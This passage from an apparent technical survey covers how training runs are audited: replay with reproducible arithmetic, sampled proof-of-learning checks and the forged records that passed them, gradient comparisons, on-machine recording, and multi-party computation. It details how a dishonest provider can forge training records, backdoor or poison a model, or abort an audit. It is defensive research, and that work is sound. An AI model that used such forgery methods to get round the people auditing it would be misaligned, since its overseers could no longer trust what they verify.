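The limitation matters less in the paper's setting, where a client pays a firm to train a model on the client's own data. The client worries that the firm will skip work or plant a backdoor. Replay shows the client nothing it isn't entitled to see, because it owns the data and receives the finished model. In an audit of a proprietary model, however, the party under suspicion owns the data and the model, and the party requesting the audit has no right to them.

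### Reproducible arithmetic since 2025

Later work has mostly dropped the rounding log and changed the arithmetic so that every machine gets the same answer. Arun and colleagues object that the log is bulky and that nothing guarantees that all differences stay in the digits that rounding removes. (They attribute the log size to a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, but Srivastava and colleagues used the 117-million-parameter version.) Their library, RepOps, fixes the order of every sum. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so a GPU can compute many entries at once, but it must add the terms within each entry one after another.

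This slows the GPU down. Training a 1-billion-parameter language model took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on a smaller GPU. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer. This version of RepOps worked only in 32-bit arithmetic and on one GPU, but developers train large models on many GPUs, usually with fewer bits.

Donaghy and colleagues removed both restrictions for OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. They trained it on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and released the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. A single seed, 42, determines the order of the data regardless of how many machines are used. An auditor can replay any step on one NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. That machine computes the 48 GPUs' shares one after another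 and adds up the results in the same order as the cluster. Engineering problems forced the team to restart the run several times, and they used the hashes to check that the repeated steps matched the earlier ones.

Donaghy and colleagues' reproducible arithmetic ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than standard software, which hurt the model's performance. They trained it on a tenth of the data that a comparable open model, OLMo 2 1B, received, and it scored 50.1 against OLMo's 61.5 on a standard set of tests. They also describe RepOps as proprietary, which is awkward because the model depends on it and is meant to be open to anyone's inspection.

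Rhyner and colleagues found a method that takes less computation and doesn't require a fixed order of addition. The three-digit computer went wrong because it rounded partway through the sum. With a fourth digit, it would have reached 1.008 in either order. If nothing is rounded along the way, the sum is the same however the hardware divides it.

Exact sums are usually expensive, but some developers now train with 4-bit numbers, which are so coarse that a 32-bit running total can often hold their products exactly. In one training run this was true of 99.2% of the results of matrix multiplication. CertiSum uses a quick calculation to confirm which results are exact and recomputes the others with slower exact methods. (For some kinds of sum that rarely pass, it uses the exact methods from the start.)

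With CertiSum, the AMD and NVIDIA runs that had diverged at the first step matched in every bit for all 200 steps. On AMD hardware, the results still matched when Rhyner and colleagues changed the number of GPUs partway through. For models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and the larger batches tested, training took 12% to 61% longer than with inexact 4-bit arithmetic, but was still faster than ordinary 16-bit training in most cases. This is a large improvement on OPEN-1B, but the trial covered only 200 steps on at most four GPUs, compared with OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps.

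Reproducing a run on the same kind of hardware the provider used adds much less overhead. Rhyner and colleagues quote an overhead of 2% for a deterministic version of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's software for training large models, which gives repeatable results only if the work is divided in the same way each time. Xia and colleagues used deterministic settings to exactly reproduce 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, has a training system that is deterministic from end to end. An auditor with the same hardware, software and division of work might be able to replay such a run exactly, but few auditors could afford the hardware.

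Each of these methods works only if the provider adopts it before training starts. If the provider trained a model without fixing the order of the sums, better arithmetic cannot recover the original rounding errors, and an exact replay may be impossible even with the provider's full cooperation.

### What replay costs, and where it works

Engineers have largely solved the problem of differing hardware for models with a few billion parameters, and the overhead is falling. The objection of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues still applies, because replay requires giving the auditor the data and weights that the provider wanted to protect. More reproducible arithmetic if anything makes this problem worse, since it lets more people, on more kinds of machine, use the released material to make an exact copy of the model.

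A full replay also takes about as much computation as the original training, plus whatever the reproducible arithmetic adds. This is trivial for 1,020 photographs. But even OPEN-1B, a small language model, took 27.8 days to train on 48 GPUs, and a single GPU of the same type would need more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues accept that nobody will replay the run on one machine, so they ask many volunteers to certify individual steps. The guarantee for the whole run then depends on volunteers covering all 80,957 steps. For a frontier model, only another large developer could afford a full replay, and the provider would be least willing to show its data to such a developer.

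Replaying only a sample of the steps takes far less compute, but the auditor still sees the data and weights for each step she checks. An outside firm could run the replay instead of the photographer, or the two sides could run it in a facility they control jointly, but the provider would have to trust the firm or the facility.

Replay works well where there is nothing to hide from the auditor, as with fully open models, or outsourced training where the client owns the data and the model. OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia are published with their data and training recipes, but according to Donaghy and colleagues outsiders cannot reproduce their weights exactly, so a reader has to trust that the developers used the published recipe. Reproducible arithmetic would let a reader check this without revealing any secrets. A photographer who suspected that such a model was trained on her pictures could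 search the published data for them herself, and a replay would confirm that the developers had left nothing out of that data.

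## Replaying samples of the run, and the problem of forged records

The auditor of a large model can usually afford to repeat only part of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, worked out a procedure for this. They designed it to settle who trained a disputed model and to check the work of hired machines, but it carries over to audits:

1. During training, the provider saves the weights after every k steps. It also records which items it used in each step, a hash of those items, and the settings.
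2. It encrypts this training record so that only the auditor can read it, then signs and publishes it.
3. The auditor checks the starting weights. If the provider claims to have drawn them at random, she runs a statistical test. If it started from an earlier model, that model needs a training record of its own.
4. She chooses some segments (stretches between one set of saved weights and the next) and asks for the data used in them.
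5. For each chosen segment, she loads the weights saved at its start, repeats the k steps, and compares her result with the weights saved at its end.

Because different hardware rounds differently, she accepts any result within a tolerance δ:

‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ

Here W is the saved weights and W′ is the weights she gets. In a model with only two weights, if the provider saved (0.500, 0.300) and she gets (0.501, 0.299), the distance is about 0.0014, which passes when δ is 0.01. The right tolerance depends on the model, the hardware and the length of the segments. Jia and colleagues suggest the average size of a few gradient steps as a rule of thumb, and mention that a law could set the acceptable range.

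Developers already save weights during training as a precaution, so keeping the record adds little work. But it takes up storage, since a run of 1,000 segments needs about 1,000 full copies of the model.

### The chance of catching a false segment

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, 10 of them are false, and the auditor checks 50 at random. The probability that her first check lands on a true segment is 990/1,000. If it does, the probability for her second is 989/999, and so on down to 941/951 for the fiftieth. Multiplying the fifty fractions gives about a 0.60 probability that she finds no false segments, so she has about a 40% chance of catching the provider. For a 95% chance, she needs about 260 checks.

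| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance of catching one with 50 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 10 | 40% | about 260 |
| 100 | over 99% | about 30 |

In a long training run, the number of checks needed to catch cheating depends almost entirely on the share of segments that are false. If the share is 1%, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, whether the run has ten thousand segments or ten million. This makes sampling attractive for large models, as long as the cheating is spread widely.

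Sampling works well in the photographer's case. The provider trained on her 12 pictures and later replaced them with tulips. Her pictures land in about 10 of the 34 batches in each pass through the data, so about 30% of the 1,700 steps are false. If the provider saved its weights after every step, checking nine random steps would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false step. If it used her pictures in only one of the fifty passes, about 10 steps would be false, and the chance would fall to 5%. Large language models often see most of their training text only once or a few times, so a single work may affect one step among many thousands.

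These figures assume that every check gives the right answer. But an honest provider can fail if rounding differences push one segment past the tolerance. If that happens in one honest segment in a thousand, an audit with 260 checks would fail an honest provider 23% of the time. The auditor can avoid this by loosening the tolerance, but then she will accept more false segments.

### If the provider can predict the checks

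Jia and colleagues have the auditor check the segments where the weights changed most in each pass through the data, rather than segments chosen at random, because they expect honest training to move in small steps and a forger would probably need large jumps.

A provider that knows this rule can make its largest movements honest and put the false ones elsewhere. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) demonstrated such an attack in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, which shares several authors with the original proposal. In the example of 1,000 segments, the auditor's chance of catching the provider falls from 40% to zero, however carefully she replays the 50 segments she chose.

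As with test items, the remedy is to make the random draw only after the provider has committed. *OVIG* computes the draw from the provider's commitments and a public random number generated only after the provider has posted them. The provider must also get only one draw. If it could withdraw a failed record and submit another, a provider with a 40% chance of being caught on each attempt would have about a 94% chance of passing within three attempts. Liu and Sharma therefore give each run a single-use number and count an abandoned attempt as a failure.

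### How forged records passed

Random selection doesn't help if a false segment can pass the auditor's replay, and the tolerance makes this possible. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, meaning she accepts recorded weights that are within 0.01 of her own result. Early in training, an honest segment might move the weights by 0.5, and a false one would probably miss by far more than 0.01. Near the end, when the model has almost stopped changing, an honest segment might move them by only 0.008. The permitted error is then larger than the movement she is checking, so she would accept almost any small movement, including one in the wrong direction.

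An earlier attack by Zhang and others exploited this. Fang and colleagues found that it worked only with loose settings, such as a tolerance that let the model differ by 10% after 100 steps, and failed when they tightened this to 1% after 10 steps. They then built attacks that worked across many settings and needed a fraction of the computation.

Fang and colleagues also tried a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the update, so that smaller updates have to match more closely. This stopped every attack known at the time, including their own. They could not prove that it would stop future attacks, because nobody knows precisely how rounding differences affect training. Nor does anyone know how to find a small set of segments whose correctness would guarantee that the rest are correct. They conclude that a provably robust check of this kind is impossible without a better understanding of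 how deep learning models train.

A forger can also leave the weights alone and change the data. Thudi and others argued in 2022 that different data can yield nearly the same weights. A gradient step uses the average gradient of a batch, and many batches have the same average. For example, two photographs that would move a weight by 0.1 and 0.5 have the same average effect, 0.3, as two that would move it by 0.2 and 0.4. A real model has millions of weights, so matching all of them exactly is far harder, but if the auditor allows a tolerance, the forger needs only a near match.

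A provider that found suitable substitutes could produce a record in which the photographer's pictures never appear and every segment passes. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers forged records for small neural networks to support false claims about the training data.

The reproducible arithmetic described in the previous section would remove the tolerance and most of this room for forgery, but only if the provider used it from the start.

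### Why an audit is harder than an ownership dispute

Jia and colleagues count a forgery as successful only if it takes fewer resources than training the model honestly. This makes sense for ownership disputes, because a thief who has the finished weights wants to avoid training and has no reason to make a forgery that takes just as many resources. The thief also doesn't know the original data order or the intermediate weights.

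The provider in an audit knows all of this, has the true record, and needs to falsify only the parts it wants to hide. It may also be willing to spend more than the original run cost, since a convincing record could save it from a lawsuit. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, which they call proof of training data. The check must withstand any computationally feasible forgery, whatever it costs. In particular, the provider must be unable to find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same weights.

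*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way for governments to enforce rules on large training runs, sets a similar standard. Shavit treats the provider as a covert party, in Aumann and Lindell's sense, but wants the system to withstand even state-backed hackers. In his design, the chips used for training occasionally log the weights in their memory, and the provider must later produce a training record that accounts for them. A record invented afterwards would have to include the weights logged during the real run. The design is high-level and has open problems, and hundreds of thousands of chips already sold may lack the security features it needs.

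### Fixing the seed and testing what the model has just seen

Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the data, which makes it harder to find a second dataset. The seed sets both the starting weights and the data order, so if the provider swaps one of the photographer's pictures for a picture of a tulip, an honest run would also start from different weights.

To check whether the saved weights really came from the declared data, they use a side effect of training. A model does unusually well on the items it has just seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. They measure it as:

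advantage = average error on held-out items − error on this item

If the model's average error is 3.2 on text it never trained on and 3.0 on a passage, that passage's advantage is 0.2. If the record is honest, the average advantage of the items in a segment should be highest for the weights saved at the end of that segment. An auditor can test this by running the saved models on a few items, which takes much less compute than replaying the training.

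Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved its weights every 1,000 steps. The peaks appeared where they expected. They found the same pattern in published Pythia models, more clearly in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the smallest. Testing 1% of the items in each segment adds about 1.3% to the compute used for training, not counting any segments the auditor replays.

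The test detected records that joined two separate runs, because the model showed no lasting advantage on data from before the join. It also detected invented weights placed between two real sets, and segments where the provider had skipped some of the declared data.

The test doesn't detect undeclared data. When Choi and colleagues secretly added code amounting to 5% of one segment's data, it missed the addition. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and replaying it revealed the discrepancy. Choi and colleagues don't claim that their methods are provably robust, and they warn that the test may need adjusting for image models trained many times over on a small dataset. The flower classifier is such a model.

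### Comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG* keeps the tolerance but applies it to gradients. The auditor replays a segment, then computes gradients on the same batch with her own final weights and with the provider's. A deliberate change can be hidden among small differences in the weights but show up more clearly in the gradients. A single distance can also hide a large change to a few weights among millions of correct ones, so the scheme compares the whole spread of differences, from the smallest to the largest.

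The limits are three times the largest differences seen in calibration, which used honest replays on different hardware. The experiments used ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. When limits set for one hardware type, dataset or text length were applied to another, they wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments, and usually far fewer.

In the first set of attacks, the provider skipped a tenth of a batch, reused an old gradient, trained at lower precision or altered the input data. The check rejected every affected segment. In a harder test, the provider knew the limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as they allowed. With no check, the attack succeeded on 86% of its targets in Qwen3-4B, a language model. The table compares the two kinds of check on that model.

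| Steps per segment | Attack success when the auditor compares weights | Attack success when she compares gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% |

On an image classifier, comparing weights missed 60% of attacks when segments were one step long and all of them when segments were ten steps or longer. On Qwen3-4B, 86% of attacks succeeded against the memory test of Choi and colleagues, which was no better than having no check. The developers of the new method ran these comparisons using simplified versions of the rival methods, so the results may understate what full versions could do.

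Longer segments reduce the provider's storage. For a simulated run of a million steps, saving the weights every 2,000 steps instead of every step cuts it from 90.6 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes. Checking 5% of the segments with a committee of five adds 14.3% to the computation. The storage and computation figures are for training only 24.9 million of the model's 4 billion parameters.

The 0% success rate applies only to segments that the auditor opens. In that run she would open 25 of 500, so a provider that cheated in one segment would have a 95% chance of that segment never being checked. To deter cheating, the scheme requires a deposit that the provider loses if it is caught. At a 5% audit rate, a deposit of about $493 is enough to make cheating unprofitable for the small training job in the paper. But if hiding the photographer's pictures, and others like them, were worth $1 million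 to the provider, the paper's formula would require a deposit of roughly $21 million.

The scheme also benefits from conditions that an audit of a secret model lacks. The client publishes the starting model, the data and the seed before hiring the provider, so the provider cannot choose them afterwards to fit the weights. A provider that trains its own model would have to commit to all three before training to give the same assurance. The committee must have an honest majority, and its members see the data in every segment they check.

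### Recording every step on the provider's machine

Liu and Sharma published a different design, Training Witnesses, in September 2026. A recording program runs on the provider's own machine and carries out the replays there, while training is under way:

1. Before each gradient step, the program records short fingerprints of the weights, the data batch and the rest of the training state.
2. After the step, it records the new weights and training state in the same way.
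3. A random draw that depends on these fingerprints decides whether to check the step. In the experiments, the program checked 1% of steps.
4. If the draw selects the step, the program repeats it and compares the results.
5. It signs each entry and links it to the one before, so the provider cannot later remove or change an entry unnoticed.

The auditor checks the finished chain and confirms that the final weights match a fingerprint in it. She doesn't have to repeat any training, and the replays run on the provider's own hardware, which avoids most of the rounding problem.

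If checking a false step always exposes it, a provider with f false steps escapes detection with probability 0.99^f. That probability is 90% for 10 false steps and 5% for 300. The photographer's 12 pictures were used in all fifty passes, so the chance of detection would be over 99%.

A provider might try to change the weights without changing their fingerprint. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change must affect many weights, and each replay also compares one randomly chosen weight. But the proof allows for changes to only a tiny share of a large model's weights, which a single comparison would almost certainly miss. The evidence that the system would catch such changes is mostly experimental. When Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model without changing its fingerprint, the system detected every attempt they report.

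They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest model, split across two GPUs, took at most 1.19 times as long as normal and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They describe split training as the most favourable setting, because the system can do some of its copying while the GPUs wait for each other.

The system depends on several assumptions that matter in an audit:

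- **The auditor holds the initial training state.** She needs the starting weights and the other values that training began with. The system does not establish what data went into an earlier model that the provider built on.
- **The provider cannot tamper with the recording program.** The program runs on a machine that the provider controls, protected by disguised code and built-in checks. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. They describe a version that replaces it with cryptographic proofs, but the practical system relies on the disguise.
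- **The weights or the whole training process are open.** The auditor has to compute the fingerprint of the final weights herself. The system does not cover models that customers can reach only through an online service.

A provider that publishes its weights but keeps its data secret could use this system to show that a particular text was not in the training data. But like bare hashes, the data fingerprints match only exact sequences, and they let anyone who holds the record test whether a known text is in it. Liu and Sharma's public website runs such tests, comparing each record with well-known text collections, but a provider with a secret dataset might regard them as a leak.

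### What each check still reveals

When the auditor does the replaying, sampling protects the data less than it might seem to. Jia and colleagues let the provider withhold its data until she asks for a segment, and they calculate the share she is likely to see:

share seen = 1 − (1 − c)^E

Here c is the fraction of each pass that the auditor checks and E is the number of passes. Suppose the provider saves the model's weights every two steps and the auditor replays one two-step segment from each of the fifty passes. She repeats only 6% of the training but sees about 95% of the photographs, because the provider reshuffles them for every pass. Replaying nine random steps would show her about a quarter of them. For a language model trained in a single pass over its data, checking 5% of the run reveals about 5% of the data.

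The weights are harder to protect. To replay a segment, the auditor needs a complete copy of the model from the start of that segment, and a copy from late in training is nearly as good as the finished product. The provider could ask her not to replay the last tenth of the run, but it would then know that it could put false segments there without having them checked.

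## Multi-party computation: computing the audit without showing the inputs

An auditor who replays even one segment needs its weights and data. Multi-party computation (MPC) lets the provider and the photographer compute the audit function together without showing each other their files. The fastest MPC protocols for machine learning use secret sharing, in which each party splits its numbers into random pieces and gives some of them to the other parties.

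### Adding and multiplying shares

Suppose the provider's secret number is 7 and the photographer's is 5. All arithmetic wraps round at 101, as a clock does at 12, so 108 counts as 7. The provider splits 7 into 40 and 68, keeps the 40 and sends her the 68. She splits 5 into 83 and 23, sends the provider the 83 and keeps the 23. She learns nothing about the provider's number from the 68, because the missing share is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100.

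To add the two secrets, each side adds the shares it holds:

| | Provider's share | Photographer's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's secret | 40 | 68 | 7 |
| Photographer's secret | 83 | 23 | 5 |
| Sum | 22 | 91 | 12 |

The two sides exchange no messages until they want to read the answer. Multiplying a secret by a public number is just as easy, because each side multiplies its own share by that number.

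Multiplying two secrets is harder:

(40 + 68) × (83 + 23) = 40·83 + 40·23 + 68·83 + 68·23

The provider can compute 40·83 and the photographer can compute 68·23, but each of the other two products needs one share from each side. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. The two sides prepare shares of all three in advance, and neither side knows the numbers themselves. Liu, Tjuawinata and colleagues (2020), in *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack*, use the triple in this way to multiply secrets x and y:

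x·y = c + (x − a)·b + (y − b)·a + (x − a)·(y − b)

Say a is 3, b is 4 and c is 12. The two sides exchange their shares of x − a and y − b and learn that these are 4 and 1. This doesn't reveal that x is 7 or that y is 5, because a and b are random and secret. Everything else in the formula is addition or multiplication by a public number, which each side can do alone. The result is 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35.

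Every multiplication of secrets therefore requires an exchange of messages and a new triple. If the parties used the same a for two secrets, the published differences would reveal how far apart the secrets were.

### Why comparisons cost more than sums

The photographer's audit has to check whether a distance is below a threshold. Each side's share of a secret number is random, so neither can tell from its own share whether the number is large or small. Liu and colleagues solve this by adding a random mask to the secret and publishing the total. The parties hold shares of each binary digit of the mask, so they can compare the mask with the total digit by digit and work out the sign of the secret. For a 64-bit number, this takes well over a hundred multiplications of secrets, though the parties can do many of them in advance.

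Neural networks make many comparisons. After most layers, a typical network applies ReLU, which compares each number with zero and replaces it with zero if it is negative. An image classifier may do this hundreds of thousands of times per image. Many classifiers end with softmax, which turns the network's scores into probabilities using exponentials and division, both of which are slow under MPC. Pentyala, Dowsley and De Cock (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Video Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, replace softmax with a simpler formula that sets negative scores to zero and divides each remaining score by their total. In their test, the classifier's accuracy was 56.8% with the replacement and 56% without it.

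The parties also cannot take a different path depending on a secret, because the choice of path would reveal it. Instead of "if p then r, otherwise s", they compute

p·r + (1 − p)·s

where p is a secret 1 or 0. They always do the work for both outcomes.

Decimals add further work. MPC works with whole numbers, so the parties might store 0.8 as 800 and 0.3 as 300. The product is 240,000, which they must divide by 1,000 to get 240, the stored form of 0.24, without seeing the product.

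### The photographer's audit under MPC

The provider enters its 1,020 training images and its weights, and the photographer enters her 50 pictures. They can run the computation themselves or send shares to a few servers with different operators, as Pentyala and colleagues do with one person's video and another's classifier. The audit then has four steps:

1. The computing parties run the agreed feature network on shares of all 1,070 pictures.
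2. For each of the 51,000 pairs, they subtract the features, square the differences and add them up. This gives the squared distance, so they don't need a square root.
3. They compare each squared distance with the squared threshold and get a shared 1 for a match or a shared 0 otherwise.
4. They add up the matches, test whether the total is zero, and reveal only the answer to that test.

For the tulip picture with features (0.8, 0.3) and the training image at (0.7, 0.4), the squared distance is 0.02. This is below the squared threshold of 0.04, so the pair adds one to the hidden total. Nobody learns which training image matched or how many did.

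This kind of calculation is well established. *MPClan* (Koti, Patil and colleagues, 2022), a set of MPC protocols for larger groups, uses the same distance to match biometric records.

If the feature network is public, its weighted sums require few messages, and most of the overhead in the first step comes from the ReLUs. It would be more efficient for each side to run the network on its own pictures and enter only the features, but a dishonest provider could then enter features that didn't come from its pictures.

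The provider enters its weights so that the parties can check them against its commitment and use the same set-up to answer questions about the finished model, such as how accurate it is. The comparison itself doesn't need the weights.

### Catching altered shares

A malicious provider could try to change the answer by changing its shares. If it added 50 to its share of a distance, a near copy would look like an unrelated picture. The photographer's own share would look as random as before, so she would not notice the change.

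Message authentication codes (MACs) prevent this. In SPDZ, the family of protocols that Liu and colleagues build on, the parties hold shares of a random secret key α. For every secret x they also hold shares of a tag:

tag = α · x

Say α is 17. The tag for 7 is 119, which wraps round to 18. If the provider raises its share from 40 to 41, the secret becomes 8, and the correct tag becomes 35. To pass the check, the provider would have to raise its share of the tag by exactly 17, but it doesn't know α, so it has one chance in 101 of guessing correctly. Real protocols use far larger numbers. With a 40-digit modulus in place of 101, the chance is at most one in 10³⁹.

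The parties can compute a correct tag for each intermediate result. The sum of two tags is the correct tag for the sum of the two secrets, and the Beaver triples have tags too, so the parties can also produce a correct tag for a product. If a tag doesn't match, the honest parties stop and reject the result.

### Two parties, or three and four with an honest majority

The claim by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues that MPC requires every party to act honestly is true only of semi-honest protocols, in which nobody checks the shares. The protocol of Liu and colleagues protects an honest party even if all the others are malicious and working together. This is called security against a dishonest majority, and two parties who distrust each other need it because each can rely only on itself.

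With three servers, the parties can assume an honest majority, meaning that at most one server cheats, and the computation becomes much faster. Each secret is the sum of three shares, and each server holds two of them:

- Server 1 holds shares 1 and 2.
- Server 2 holds shares 2 and 3.
- Server 3 holds shares 3 and 1.

Multiplying two secrets produces nine products of shares, and at least one server holds both shares in each product. Each server adds up the products it can compute, masks the total with a random number, and sends the result as a single number. The random numbers cancel out across the servers. In the semi-honest version, the servers need neither Beaver triples nor computationally intensive encryption.

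Pentyala and colleagues measured how long a network of about 1.5 million parameters took to classify the emotion in a video of three to five seconds. The times include the preparation phase.

| Computing parties | Who may cheat | Semi-honest protocol | Malicious protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Either one | 8.5 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Three | At most one | 13 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Four | At most one | not tested | 18 seconds |

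Protection against a malicious server multiplied the time by less than four with three servers, but by about 16 with two parties. The slowdown can therefore be fairly small if most of the servers are honest. Liu and colleagues report a factor of only 2 to 2.7 for their own protocol, compared with semi-honest schemes that also tolerate a dishonest majority.

Any two of the three servers hold all three shares, so together they could read the training images and the weights. Keeping these private therefore requires that no two servers collude, which is a demanding condition for an audit. If the provider and the photographer each run one server, both must trust the operator of the third not to collude with the other side.

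### False inputs

MACs protect a number only after a party has entered it, and security against malicious parties doesn't cover false inputs. If the provider leaves the photographer's 12 pictures out of its input, every MAC is still correct and the model passes the audit.

The photographer can also enter false inputs. Since MPC hides her pictures, the provider can't tell whether she is asking about her own work or using 50 pictures from a stock library to find out what is in the training set. The two sides could agree that she must use a list that an outside body has checked and signed. Without that, the provider has less control over the questions than if she showed them openly.

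### Stopping before the verdict

At the end of the computation, the verdict is still split into shares, and one party has to send its share first. If the photographer does, the provider can read the verdict and, if it is a fail, say that its connection dropped instead of sending its own share.

Better protocol design cannot remove this problem in general. Cleve's *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) considers two parties who exchange messages to agree on a random bit. At every stage, each party has a fallback bit that it must output if the other quits. Before any messages pass, the two fallback bits are independent and agree only by chance. By the end they should be the same. At some point in between, one party must therefore know more about the outcome than the other, and that party can quit if it dislikes the likely result.

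If the two parties always agree when neither quits, Cleve's theorem shows that a cheat can shift the odds by at least

1 / (8r + 2)

where r is the number of rounds. With 100 rounds, a fair coin can be made to land on the cheat's side at least 50.12% of the time. More rounds may reduce the advantage but never remove it. The cheat needs only to follow the protocol and stop at the right moment, and the result extends to larger groups if half or more of the parties are corrupt, as Chung, Guo and colleagues also note in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*.

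Cleve's proof that two parties cannot toss a fair coin also limits MPC as a general method. If a two-party protocol could guarantee for every function that either both sides get the result or neither does, the parties could use it to toss a fair coin. Protocols for a dishonest majority therefore usually offer only "security with abort", under which an honest party gets either the correct result or none, and a cheat may see the result before stopping. With an honest majority, fairness is possible, and Koti and colleagues provide it against malicious parties.

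The photographer can improve her position by having the provider send her its share of the verdict and get nothing back until she has read the verdict. The provider then can't wait for the verdict before deciding whether to quit. But it knows its own files, and if it suspects the audit will go badly, it can quit earlier or refuse to start.

The two sides could agree that stopping counts as failing the audit. They would need to know who stopped, or a photographer who expected the provider to pass could disconnect and blame the provider. Some protocols offer "identifiable abort", which identifies at least one cheating party when the computation fails.

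### Convincing outsiders

If the provider passes the audit, the photographer is convinced because she took part and knows that she didn't cheat. Another photographer has no such assurance, because if all the servers colluded, they could produce any result, along with a plausible record of the computation.

*Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) extends SPDZ so that anyone with the protocol's record can check the result. The main phase of the computation takes about twice as much work as in ordinary SPDZ. If all the servers collude, they still can't forge a result that passes the check, but they could combine their shares to read the inputs.

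Later protocols replace the record with a short proof. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023), a survey, gives a definition in which the checker needs only the protocol's public settings, the commitments to the inputs, the result and the proof. In *Publicly Auditable MPC-as-a-Service with succinct verification and universal setup* (2021), the servers produce such a proof alongside the result, and the time to check it grows only with the logarithm of the computation's size. In the flower case, a court could check that the committed folder passes the test against the photographer's committed list, but it would still need other evidence that the provider trained the model on that folder.

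### Tying the audit to the training run

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system that addresses the problem of false inputs. Arc is designed for cases such as several banks training a credit model together without sharing their customers' records. If someone later questions a decision, an audit has to use the same data and model that produced it.

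In principle, the banks could run training, predictions and audits as one long MPC that is secure against malicious parties. Nobody could then swap the data between stages, because it would never leave the computation. Lycklama and colleagues rejected this for two reasons. MPC slows down badly as the number of parties grows, and a service may have many customers and several auditors. The servers would also have to store shares of all the data and the model, and periodically refresh those shares, for as long as anyone might request an audit.

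Arc keeps the stages separate and links them with receipts:

1. Before training, each data owner commits to its data. The computing parties check that the shares it enters match the commitment.
2. They draw the random choices for training jointly, so that no one can manipulate the data order. After training, they commit to those choices and to the finished model, and sign the set of commitments. The data owners sign it too.
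3. When a customer requests a prediction, the system adds commitments to the customer's input and to the answer. The customer keeps the resulting receipt.
4. To request an audit, the customer presents the receipt. The owners of the data and the model enter them again, and the parties check everything against the receipt before they compute the audit function.

If a party enters something different in the last step or deliberately stops the audit, the others know which party it was. Lycklama and colleagues require identifiable abort at this stage because a malicious party could otherwise block audits without consequences. Only the computing parties learn who is at fault, since letting the public see it too would add prohibitive overhead.

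#### Checking inputs without recomputing the hash

The obvious way to check an input against its commitment is to recompute a hash under MPC, but hash functions consist largely of the operations that MPC does slowly. Arc treats the inputs as the coefficients of a polynomial instead. For the inputs 7 and 5, it is

g(B) = 7·B + 5·B²

The owner commits to this polynomial before training. At the audit, the parties pick a random value for B, say 3, and evaluate the polynomial on their shares, which needs only sums and multiplication by public numbers. The answer is 21 + 45 = 66. If the owner has entered 7 and 6 this time, the answer is 75. The owner must also prove that the committed polynomial gives the same answer, which it can't do if the inputs have changed. (A random mask hides the answer itself, which would otherwise reveal something about the data.)

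Two different polynomials of this form with two coefficients agree for at most two values of B. Polynomials for longer lists of inputs can agree for more values, but B comes from such a huge range that the chance of picking one of them is negligible.

Lycklama and colleagues compared this method with recomputing hashes and with a scheme that commits to each number separately. The table gives training times for three semi-honest servers on a fast local network. Some of the longer times are extrapolated.

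| Model | Parameters | Training under MPC | Added by Arc's method | Added by hashing | Added by separate commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction | 3,000 | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
| Handwritten digits | 431,000 | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| Small photographs | 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| BERT, a language model | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

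Arc's checks for a single prediction take at least ten times as long as the prediction, but still only a few seconds to a few minutes. The customer's receipt is 720 bytes whatever the size of the model. With separate commitments, the receipt for the photograph classifier would be 5 gigabytes.

#### What Arc offers the photographer

She could submit one of her pictures to the provider's service, keep the receipt and ask for an audit of that prediction. The receipt identifies the model that made the prediction, so the provider couldn't use a different model in the audit. One of Arc's audit functions estimates how much each training example contributed to a prediction by comparing the example's features with those of the submitted picture, which is close to the test she wants. She would have to request a separate audit for each of her 50 pictures, because the protocol keeps only the submitted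 picture and the prediction secret and broadcasts any further inputs to all the parties.

The signatures on Arc's training receipt are reliable because at least one of the computing parties was honest. A provider that trained its model alone has no such party to vouch for it. Arc allows this but requires the provider to add a proof of training, which shows cryptographically that the committed data produced the committed weights. Lycklama and colleagues considered accepting the kind of training record that Jia and colleagues proposed in place of this proof, but found it unattractive because its security rests on heuristic assumptions and the parties would have to repeat the training under MPC to check it.

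The provider could avoid the need for a proof by having independent servers train the model under MPC from the start. The 5.4 days in the table are for one pass over 2,500 examples, starting from a pretrained BERT model. Lycklama and colleagues did not measure this training with malicious security over a long-distance network, which they describe as beyond the current state of the art.

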